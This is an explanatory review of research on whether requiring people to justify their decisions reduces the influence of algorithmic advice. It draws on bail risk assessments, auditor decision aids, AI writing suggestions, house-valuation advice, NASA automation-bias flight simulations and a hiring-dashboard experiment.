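# Does Having to Justify a Choice Reduce the Influence of Algorithmic Advice?

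## What counts as justifying a choice, and how is an algorithm's influence measured?

Algorithmic advice is an answer, prediction or recommendation that a formula, computer program or AI model produces for a person who makes the final decision. For example, a judge may see a risk score for a defendant, or a family doctor may see an estimate of a patient's chance of having cancer. Older research, much of it on auditors and pilots, uses the term "decision aid" for the tool that gives the advice. People who see such advice before they decide tend to move towards it, which improves their decisions when the advice is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Requiring people to justify their decisions seems like an easy safeguard, because having to give reasons motivates them to think the case through. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this safeguard, with conflicting results, partly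 because they asked participants for different things and measured the effect in different ways.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) gives an example from outside the laboratory. On August 18, 2017, a trial judge had to decide whether to keep Mercedes in jail until trial on charges over a road-rage shooting and, separately, over 349 bags of heroin. For each set of charges the judge had a Public Safety Assessment, a tool that combines nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, into a score out of 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new crime. In the heroin case the scores were 5 and 6. Both assessments came with a recommendation against release, but the judge ordered Mercedes released under monitoring. He explained that the high scores in the heroin case came largely from a "pending charge",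 the shooting, although Mercedes had not been out on release for it at the time. He also said he had doubts about the evidence.

State law required the trial judge to explain his decision. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), a court whose order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must explain why in the release document. The Supreme Court of New Jersey enforced this rule in *State v. Baker* (2017), sending a case back because the trial court had departed from a recommendation to detain without writing down why. Written reasons also let a reviewing court check the judge's reasoning. In Mercedes's case, the Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge about the pending charge but criticised him for treating two drug convictions as one and for giving little weight to nine missed court dates. It sent that case back as well.

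Nobody can tell from such a case whether the duty to explain changed the decision. New Jersey judges heard 14,016 detention motions in 2017 and granted 8,043 of them, but we can't tell from those totals how many they would have granted if they had not seen a recommendation, or if they had not had to explain departing from it. Finding out takes an experiment, and the experimenter has to decide exactly what people must justify.

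### What the person must justify

The New Jersey provision requires justification of disagreement, meaning that the decision-maker must give reasons only when departing from the advice. Such a rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it could plausibly strengthen the algorithm's influence. Judges who agree may still give reasons. In the companion case, the judge who detained Hassan Travis in line with the recommendation listed six.

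Unconditional justification requires people to give reasons for every decision, whether or not it matches the advice. Agreeing then takes as much writing as disagreeing, so people can't avoid writing by going along with the advice. Experiments with auditors have used this form. Some researchers ask for reasons only occasionally, as in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, where participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. No algorithm advised them, and the requirement lowered their confidence but did not change their accuracy or how they made their judgments.

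In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to someone else. People need not write anything when they decide, but any effect of the expectation occurs while they are deciding, and it may depend on what the later questions will be about. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes process accountability, under which people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, under which they answer only for how it turned out. Under hybrid systems, they answer for both. Process accountability ranges from rules that prescribe each step of a job to a looser form common in laboratories. In the looser form, participants are told only that researchers will read their reasons and rate the quality, and they know as little as possible about what the researchers would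 like to hear.

Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament with 137 questions about world events. Forecasters who answered for outcomes became more accurate than those who answered for process, while process accountability did more to make people's knowledge useful to others. The tournament measured forecasting skill, not an algorithm's influence, but its results give researchers good reason to specify which form of accountability they used.

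Telling people that they are responsible for a choice asks the least of them. *Check the box! (2023)*, an experiment on hiring, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did, but it tested the two together. Its 93 participants, nearly all students, chose applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated each one. One group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings and that "You are responsible for the selection decision." They then read that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. If this group had checked the dashboard more carefully than the others, the experiment could not have shown which message was the cause. The group did not check more carefully, so combining the messages did little harm to the conclusion, but a reader who sees the study labeled "responsibility"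 would not know that it also tested accountability. The participants never had to give their reasons, and the experimenters told them afterwards that the announcement had been part of the design.

It also matters when people are asked to justify their choice. Those who write down reasons before seeing the advice have already committed to an answer, and that commitment may change how they treat the advice, regardless of how good their reasons are.

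### Measuring movement towards the advice

Influence is the change in a person's answer that seeing the advice causes, compared with what the person would have answered without it. For numerical estimates, psychologists have a simple design that comes close to observing this directly. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. The literature calls this the judge-advisor system. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

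weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 140, and settles on 116. They have moved 16 of the 40 units between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4. Staying at 100 would give a weight of 0, and adopting 140 would give 1. A final answer of 96 would give −0.1 because it moves away from the advice.

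The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two nearly coincide, the measure can become very large: a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 105 yield a weight of 5. Researchers usually cut values off at 0 and 1, but in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) allowed values from −5 to 5 to capture people who became more confident than the advice.

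An average weight can also hide two different patterns. A group average of 0.4 may mean that everyone moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, with over 1,100 online participants, people left their answers essentially unchanged in roughly half of cases or more. The researchers therefore describe advice-taking as two steps, deciding whether to use the advice and then deciding how far to move. Having to give reasons might affect either step, and the average alone would not be enough to tell which.

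*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms (2022)* defines two common measures for decisions that are choices rather than estimates. The agreement fraction is the share of cases in which the person's answer matches the algorithm's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the algorithm's answer. Agreement is weaker evidence of influence, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. If a person initially agrees with the algorithm in five of ten cases and switches to its answer in two of the other five, the agreement fraction is 0.7 and the switch fraction is 0.4.

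Measuring how often people switch to the algorithm's advice requires a first answer given without it, but at work people often see the advice straight away. Researchers can instead compare a baseline group that sees no prediction with a group that sees the algorithm predict a particular option. Influence is the rate at which people choose that option when they see the prediction, minus the rate when they don't. *No Thoughts Just AI (2025)*, an experiment on screening résumés, includes such a baseline. Without AI recommendations, participants picked White and non-White candidates at similar rates. With recommendations, their choices closely followed the AI's, whichever group it favoured and whether its bias was moderate or severe. The baseline makes it possible to attribute the bias in their choices to the recommendations rather than to their existing preferences. This kind of comparison measures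 the effect on a group but can't identify which people in it were influenced.

### Why a test of justification needs four groups

To find out whether having to justify a choice weakens an algorithm's influence, a researcher has to measure that influence both with and without the demand for reasons. Each measurement compares people who received the advice with people who didn't, so the study needs four groups. The figures below are invented.

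| | No prediction shown | Algorithm shown to predict the option | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 50% choose the option | 70% choose the option | 20 percentage points |
| Justification | 60% choose the option | 70% choose the option | 10 percentage points |

A study that included only the groups with advice would find 70% in both and conclude that justification made no difference, even though the algorithm's influence had halved. People who had to give reasons were already more inclined to choose the option on their own, and the algorithm added less. Such a study could also mistake a drop in agreement for a drop in influence. If justification lowered the rate from 50% to 40% without advice and from 70% to 60% with it, agreement would fall by ten points while influence stayed at 20 points.

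The size of the drop depends somewhat on how influence is measured. In the table, 50 of every 100 people would not choose the recommended option without advice, and the advice persuades 20 of them, or 40%. When people must justify their choice, it persuades 10 of 40, or 25%. (This assumes that the advice drives nobody away from the option.) By this measure, influence falls by three eighths rather than by half. The difference matters when justification greatly changes how many people would choose the option without advice.

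A study with four groups also needs roughly 2,900 people, each making a single choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point drop in influence in the table at the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing only two groups takes about a quarter as many people for a difference of the same size. Asking each person for many choices reduces the number of people needed, but a small study that finds no effect of justification on influence may have been too small to detect one.

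The estimate-and-revise design avoids part of the problem, because each participant's first estimate serves as their answer without advice. Two groups can then be enough, provided that participants who must give reasons are told so before their first estimate. If they are told only when they receive the advice, their revisions combine the effects of the advice and of having to think again.

### Influence and error

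Influence by itself is neither good nor bad. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *Show me the evidence (2026)* gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Automation bias concerns how a person decides, and means using an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. A recruiter who accepts a correct ranking without opening any files shows automation bias but makes no error. If a recruiter reads every file and still accepts a wrong ranking, that is overreliance for reasons other than automation bias.

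Researchers count overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the "traditional view", which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. This includes answers that people had already given before they saw the advice, so the advice didn't change them. Another ten experiments looked only at cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, and measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. The second method is a better measure of influence. It also shows a possible downside of reducing influence, because if justification makes people resist all advice equally, they will make fewer errors of overreliance but more of underreliance.

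### How strongly people follow algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides a useful baseline for the influence of algorithmic advice before considering whether justification reduces it. Participants received identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph after being advised that it was 163 pounds, one pound off the truth. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, 0.38 and 0.26 for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive, and 0.50 and 0.35 in a repeat of the photograph task.

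So lay people moved between a third and a half of the way towards the advice of an algorithm they knew almost nothing about. This influence was substantial, though short of deference, and arguably too weak for the quality of the advice. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. They judged that its advice should get a weight of 1, but participants gave it an average weight of 0.34. A safeguard that weakened the algorithm's influence would have made these participants less accurate.

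Seventy people who worked in US national security, and who made forecasts in their jobs more often than the online comparison group, responded differently to advice. They estimated the weight in the photograph and judged the probability of three events, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by a given date. They discounted advice from every source, with weights that a later review puts between 0.15 and 0.30, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The lay participants' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it was labelled as coming from a human. This comparison rests on only three events, and on one of them, a question about sanctions over a cyber attack, the advice gave a probability of only 12% to something that then happened. The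 groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older and nearly all men.

Newer work shows that professional experience does not always bring resistance to algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), British family doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients with possible bowel cancer and saw the output of a real cancer-risk calculator. They weighed the calculator and their own judgment about equally, and the calculator kept most of its influence when it conflicted with their first judgment. The same paper's review of earlier studies is the source of the range for the security professionals. The two groups may have differed because the doctors received advice from an established medical tool in their own field, while the security professionals saw a number labeled "algorithm", but no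 experiment has compared the two situations directly.

The preference for algorithms over people also varies with the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more often in response to AI advice than to human advice when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes. They responded more to human advice when detecting sarcasm, a task that 80% of them thought people do better.

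In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity (2026)*, bare answers from an AI had little influence on people's moral choices, while answers with reasons moved people about as much as a human majority did. A study that adds reasons from the AI tests the effect of explanation, which is easily confused with the effect of asking people to justify their own choices. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had swayed them. Asking participants whether an algorithm influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their answers with and without its advice.

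## What happens when people must justify every choice made with a decision aid?

Auditors use decision aids to counter their own biases and make their judgments more consistent, and they know that others may question those judgments later. Accounting researchers therefore had good reason to study decision aids and justification together, and did so long before the current generation of AI. In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, Ashton (1990) studied three pressures on decision makers: financial incentives, performance feedback and a requirement to justify their answers. Professional auditors sorted bond issues into rating categories, a task where researchers can check each answer against the bond's actual rating. In the subtitle, Ashton called the effects of all three pressures "paradoxical".

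In *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001) compared people who didn't have to give reasons, people who had to justify every decision, and people who had to justify only their disagreements with the aid. Having to justify every decision improved performance when people worked without an aid. When they had the aid, the same requirement neither improved their performance nor made them agree with the aid more often. Having to justify disagreements made people agree with the aid more in every condition of the experiment.

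### From agreement to influence

Having to justify every choice did not change how often people agreed with the aid, but it probably reduced the aid's influence. People who had to give reasons performed better on their own, and people who are right more often will usually match a good aid more often, even without seeing its answer.

An invented example shows the size of this effect. Suppose people choose between two options and the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without seeing the aid or having to give reasons, people are right in 60. If their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, both are right in 48 cases (60% of 80) and both are wrong in 8 (40% of 20), so their answers match in 56. If having to give reasons raises people's own accuracy to 70 cases, both are right in 56 and both are wrong in 6, so their answers match in 62. The figures for people who see the aid are also invented, but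 they follow the pattern that Jones and colleagues found.

| | Match the aid's answer without seeing it | Match the aid's answer after seeing it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 56% | 80% | 24 points |
| Unconditional justification | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| Justification of disagreement | 56% | 88% | 32 points |

In the first two rows, agreement stays at 80% while influence falls by a quarter. How far influence falls depends on the aid's accuracy. If a person working alone is right in a share p of cases and the aid is right in a share a, their answers match in a share pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). Each percentage point of accuracy the person gains then raises this match rate by 2a − 1 points, which is 0.6 points for an aid that is right 80% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time.

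The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If having to give reasons helped mainly in the cases that the aid gets wrong, people working alone would match its answers less often when they had to give reasons. Unchanged agreement among those who saw the aid would then mean that its influence had grown. To settle this, a researcher would have to compare the unaided group's answers with the aid's, case by case.

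Having to justify every choice improved performance among people without the aid but not among those with it, so seeing the aid seems to have improved performance less when people had to give reasons. This conclusion is tentative, because a clear effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ. People with a good aid may also have had less room to improve.

The effect of requiring people to justify disagreeing with a decision aid is the easiest to interpret. Nobody can justify disagreeing with an aid they haven't seen, so the comparison group without the aid is the same whether or not people with the aid must give reasons. If the requirement raises agreement with the aid, it therefore raises the aid's influence by the same amount. Jones and colleagues recommended the requirement for this reason, as a cheap policy or software feature for organisations that want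 a decision aid to have more influence.

Jones and colleagues also found partial support for the idea that people perform better when they must justify only their disagreements with the aid than when they must justify every choice. One would expect this if the aid was more accurate than its users, because agreeing with it more often would make them right more often. With a poor aid, the same requirement could make them perform worse.

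### Written reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions

Few researchers have tested written justification on people who use current AI models. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Think Before You Accept*, and knew of only one earlier study in writing education that had asked students to justify accepting or rejecting AI output. Students in the earlier study were also taught how to work with AI, so the effect of writing reasons can't be separated from the effect of the teaching. Some university teachers in Australia already require a "decision log", in which students write 50 to 75 words about each AI output they use or reject.

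Tao and colleagues carried out their experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then produced eight suggestions for revising each proposal. Four were sound. The researchers had the model build a different flaw into each of the other four:

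- a made-up or misapplied theory, supported by fictitious references
- a source of data that had nothing to do with the proposal
- a logically wrong interpretation of the possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis placed after a long background section

The students saw all eight suggestions at once, along with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. A second group of 64 did the same and also wrote a brief reason for each decision (unconditional justification).

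| | Clicks only | Clicks and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and the drop was statistically significant for each of the four flaws. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, but that difference could easily be chance. On average, students who only clicked accepted 5.8 of the eight suggestions, including 2.6 flawed ones, while students who wrote reasons accepted 5.1, including 1.6 flawed ones. If accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as correct, students who only clicked made the correct decision 58% of the time, compared with about 73% for those who wrote reasons.

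A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions with a single choice, as commercial writing assistants usually allow, and 32% did so. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted them all, so making people decide one item at a time apparently did nothing to discourage wholesale acceptance. Requiring written reasons as well halved the rate, although the difference from the clicks-only group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

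Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time might explain the result, and so might a suspicion that anyone who asks for reasons must have planted some bad suggestions. They point out that suspicion alone should have made students reject sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. This is a fair argument against indiscriminate distrust, but suspicion could also have led students to read more carefully and find the real flaws. The researchers propose a better comparison, in which another group would write for just as long about something other than the merits of the suggestions.

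Many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote a few words of approval, such as "worth adding", and some who rejected them wrote "Not really necessary" for all four. Among those who rejected the made-up theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their hypothesis or had no bearing on it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that it might be false. One had tried to verify the theory and thought the journal's name "sounds fabricated".

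Rejecting theories that contradicted their own argument worked well for students in this experiment, because the researchers had designed the sound theoretical suggestion to strengthen the student's hypothesis. The same habit would lead students to reject good advice that challenged their position. So the finding that written reasons did not reduce acceptance of sound suggestions may depend on the kind of sound suggestions the students saw.

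No group revised its proposals without AI, so strictly speaking the experiment measured how selectively students accepted advice, not how much it influenced them. The missing group hardly matters for the made-up theory, because almost nobody would have invented the same theory and references alone, so nearly every acceptance reflects the AI's influence. It matters more for problems such as an unclear sentence, which a student who had to think harder about the draft might have corrected without help.

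Tao and colleagues found that having to justify every choice affected people who had advice, whereas Jones and colleagues found no effect. One possible reason is how often the advice was wrong. Half the suggestions in the writing experiment were flawed, far more than students would normally get from a current model. If only one in eight had been flawed, and students had accepted flawed and sound suggestions at the same rates as before, they would have accepted 79% of all suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons and 80% when they did. A study that measured only overall agreement would have found almost no effect, even though justification reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Jones and colleagues also measured performance, which should have risen somewhat in such a case, but a small rise is easy to miss.

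The two requirements may also have directed people's attention differently. The students had to explain what they thought of the AI's suggestion, which was hard to do without considering it. But someone justifying a decision can often write about the facts of the case without mentioning the aid.

Another recent experiment supports the idea that it matters what people are asked to think about. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several designs that made people think before they used an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Participants missed errors in the AI's work most often with the "WhatIf" design and least often with the "Assumptions" design. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.19). The experiment did not test written justification itself.

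### Pressure to justify without written reasons

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) varied the pressure to justify a decision by changing its purpose, without asking for written reasons. Managers make operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, and reporting decisions, such as what value to give it in the accounts. Outsiders review and question reported figures, so the researchers expected people to feel more pressure to justify reporting decisions.

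The 410 participants, recruited on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar houses. Some were deciding whether to sell, and others were reporting the house's value on an application for a small business loan. After making a first estimate, they received a valuation from either an algorithm called eValEstate or an estate agent called Val Jones, and then gave a final estimate. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. The valuation was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate.

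The table shows the average weight on advice. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the combined averages for both advisers, assuming the groups were similar in size.

| | No accuracy rate | 90% accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, deciding whether to sell | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
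| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, those filling in a loan application gave its advice much more weight than those deciding whether to sell. Someone who first valued the house at $300,000 would have seen advice of $282,000. With the average weight for each situation, their final estimate would have been about $290,500 when considering a sale and $287,000 when applying for a loan. The algorithm had more influence in the situation with more pressure to justify, the opposite of what a safeguard is meant to achieve. The advice was based on each person's first estimate, not the house's true value, so we can't tell from the experiment whether following it more closely was a mistake.

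The difference between 0.72 and 0.53 is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted it. They had hypothesized that people under pressure would examine an adviser more critically, notice that a 90% accuracy rate is less than perfect, and hold this against an algorithm more than against a person. The averages fit that hypothesis, since the accuracy rate increased the weight on advice in every case except the algorithm in the loan application.

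Alternatively, the loan applicants may have already followed the algorithm so closely that the accuracy rate could add little to its influence. But the estate agent's advice reached a weight of 0.79 in the same situation, so there was still some room for an increase. The statistical support for the researchers' account is modest, however. Among participants advised by the algorithm, the evidence that the accuracy rate mattered less for the loan application was only marginal (p = 0.06), even though the researchers used one-sided tests.

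It is also uncertain how much of the effect came from pressure to justify. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked participants how concerned they had been about being able to justify using the advice to others. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was only slightly higher for the loan application (3.82) than for the decision to sell (3.44), and neither group was very concerned. The two situations also differ in other ways. An owner who asks too much for a house can lower the price later, but an applicant who overstates its value on a loan form may get into trouble. Since the advice was always lower than the first estimate, moving towards it was also the cautious choice for an applicant.

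Caution alone doesn't explain all the figures, though. It should also have moved applicants towards the estate agent's lower valuation, but when the agent's advice came without an accuracy rate, it had about the same weight in both situations. The algorithm seems to have appealed to loan applicants in particular, and Aghazadeh and colleagues suspected that this was because it appeared objective.

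The researchers tested this idea in a second experiment, in which 101 people had to value a house for a loan application. They told half to aim for an accurate estimate and half to aim for an objective one, and asked them to explain in their own words what that meant. When participants then chose an adviser, 54% of those aiming for objectivity chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those aiming for accuracy. The difference was again marginal (p = 0.07), although a measure that included the strength of people's preferences gave a somewhat clearer result (p = 0.04). The experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not how far they followed the advice. Participants thought that algorithms were more prone to error but that people were more prone to bias, which suggests why pressure to justify a choice might favour an algorithm. An applicant who worries about seeming biased may find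 the algorithm's figure easier to defend, even without believing that it is more accurate.

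## Does expecting to be held accountable make people check an automated recommendation?

The house-valuation experiments used a loan application to make people feel they might have to defend a figure, but on average participants felt little such concern. A more direct method is to tell people they will have to answer for what they do. Psychologists working with NASA did this in the 1990s to find out whether accountability would make people check cockpit computers against their other instruments. At the time, these computers planned routes and detected faults as well as flying the plane.

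### Obeying an aid that the gauges contradict

The group tested students on a simplified flight simulator. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They had three things to watch on the screen:

- a moving circle, which they had to keep lined up with the aircraft's symbol by using a joystick
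- a map, where the aircraft passed red and blue markers and each colour called for a different button
- four gauges, which called for one response when a single gauge entered its red zone and another when three did so together

Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events in a corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Students could check an instruction with a quick look at the gauges or map, but they had to take their eyes off the circle to do it.

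The eight flights had 100 events in total. On six of them the aid gave no alert, and a student who failed to respond made an omission error. Pressing the wrong button didn't count as an omission, because it showed that the student had noticed something. On another six the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. A student who followed the instruction made a commission error.

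| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Silent events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall because it was usually right. But students with the aid did hardly better than if they had obeyed every message without looking at the gauges, which would have produced correct responses to 88 of the 100 events. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six false instructions, and only one student followed none.

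Every student with the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. When asked about the aid, they underestimated it, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Commission errors were more common among students who thought the aid made them more accurate and among those who felt it let them "off-load responsibility" (correlations of 0.59 and 0.66). The second correlation makes accountability look like a promising remedy, since accountability is meant to stop people from handing over responsibility.

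A student who makes a commission error may have followed the aid without looking at the gauge, or may have seen that the gauge contradicted the aid and believed the aid anyway. Accountability could reduce both kinds of error, but it would reduce only the first kind by making people check, so it helps to measure checking as well as count errors.

### Feeling accountable and being made accountable

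Early reports from the NASA group suggested that accountability reduces automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people in a simulated cockpit were significantly less prone to the bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. The two reports share four authors and each covers two groups of participants, so they probably draw on the same experiments and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

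Both results compare people by how accountable they felt, whereas a randomised experiment compares people whom the researchers did and didn't make accountable. The two comparisons gave different results for the pilots. In 1998, the researchers reported that imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis that sorted them by whether they reported feeling accountable.

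Such a correlation can easily appear even when accountability has no effect. In a group of 100 imaginary pilots, 50 are careful and check 80% of the automation's instructions, while the other 50 check 40%. Forty of the careful pilots and 10 of the others say they feel accountable, but the feeling doesn't change how they fly. The pilots who feel accountable will check 72% of instructions on average, and the rest will check 48%. If an experimenter made a random half of these pilots accountable, both halves would check about 60%.

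Pilots may also feel accountable because they checked. A pilot who has just verified every instruction has good reason to say he felt answerable for the flight. When pilots in this study explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that hadn't been there, so their accounts of their own thinking were unreliable.

The 1998 results fit two explanations. The first is that feeling accountable does make pilots check more, but the experimenters' instructions did not increase that feeling enough to matter. This is plausible because airline pilots already answer to regulators, employers and colleagues, and may feel no more accountable when a psychologist asks for an explanation after a simulated flight. The second is that careful pilots tend to feel more accountable, but the feeling itself does not make them check more.

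Skitka, Mosier and Burdick provided better evidence in 2000, again from simulated flights. *Check the box!* reports that people whom the researchers made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, processed information more carefully and verified the system more often. The difference came from what the researchers told people beforehand, so it can't be explained just by careful people describing themselves as accountable.

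It probably matters that these people were held accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. The simulator gives students several tasks at once, and looking at a gauge takes time away from the joystick. Students who expected questions only about how closely they had followed the circle would have a reason to check the gauges less. In most jobs that involve automation, people likewise have more to attend to than they can manage, so holding them accountable for one part of the job may lead them to neglect another.

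A smaller experiment is consistent with the 2000 study. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 undergraduates identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers made accountable. This suggests that accountable students followed the less reliable aid less readily. However, the difference would also disappear if they had done worse with the more reliable aid, for instance by second-guessing it. Each of the four combinations of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, too few for much confidence in the pattern.

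### Telling people to check, and telling them why

If people fail to check because nobody has made it their job, an instruction to check should be enough. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with the same simulator, in which students flew either alone or with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. The experimenters told a third of the crews that they could verify the aid's instructions, as in the earlier experiments, and another third that they must. They told the remaining third that they must verify, and also explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

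| What the crew heard | False instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of how an aid can mislead led to a statistically significant reduction in commission errors. Skitka concluded that the order to verify had no effect, although the average number of these errors was lower with it and the experiment might have missed a modest benefit. The on-screen reminder and the co-pilot made no significant difference either. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because people remember the explanation more easily when the aid has just given an instruction than when it has given none.

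The co-pilot result is only weak evidence about accountability. A co-pilot is a possible audience for the pilot's decisions but also shares responsibility for them, and people often put in less effort when others are doing the same task.

*Check the box!*, the hiring experiment in which a message about legal responsibility failed to increase checking, found a similar contrast two decades later. One group read that message. Another read a warning that an AI had rated the applicants, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. A control group learned only how the dashboard worked.

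Participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, and then did the same for a job as manager of a psychosocial facility. The experimenters built three mistakes into the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it failed to recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open applicants' individual pages to find the mistakes. Software recorded every page they opened, how often they clicked and how long they stayed.

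| | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed assessments opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Interview transcripts opened, second post | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first post (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second post (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

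Pilots who read the message about responsibility were more likely to say that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the software recorded no significant increase in their checking (first row of the table). A researcher who had only the questionnaire might have concluded that responsibility made people check.

With around 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a useful effect of the message about responsibility. For the first post, people who read the message opened about two more detailed assessments than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from four fewer to eight more. That range includes the warning's estimated effect of about seven more.

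The warned group also scored significantly higher than the control group on only four of 18 measures of checking. Three of those four measured nearly the same thing: pages, clicks and time spent on the interview transcripts for the second post. People who opened more of the detailed assessments tended to choose more suitable applicants, but the warned group, which opened more of them for the first post, chose no better than the others. The control group already got more than four out of five right on average, so there was little room for improvement.

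In both experiments, the most effective message told people something about errors. The warning in the hiring experiment also told people to check everything, so its effect may not be due only to the information about errors. But the message about responsibility and Skitka's second set of instructions also included an obligation to verify. An obligation alone leaves people to decide how much checking is enough. Someone who trusts the dashboard can take a quick look and feel that they have done their duty. If they know that the ratings may be wrong, they have a reason to look for errors.

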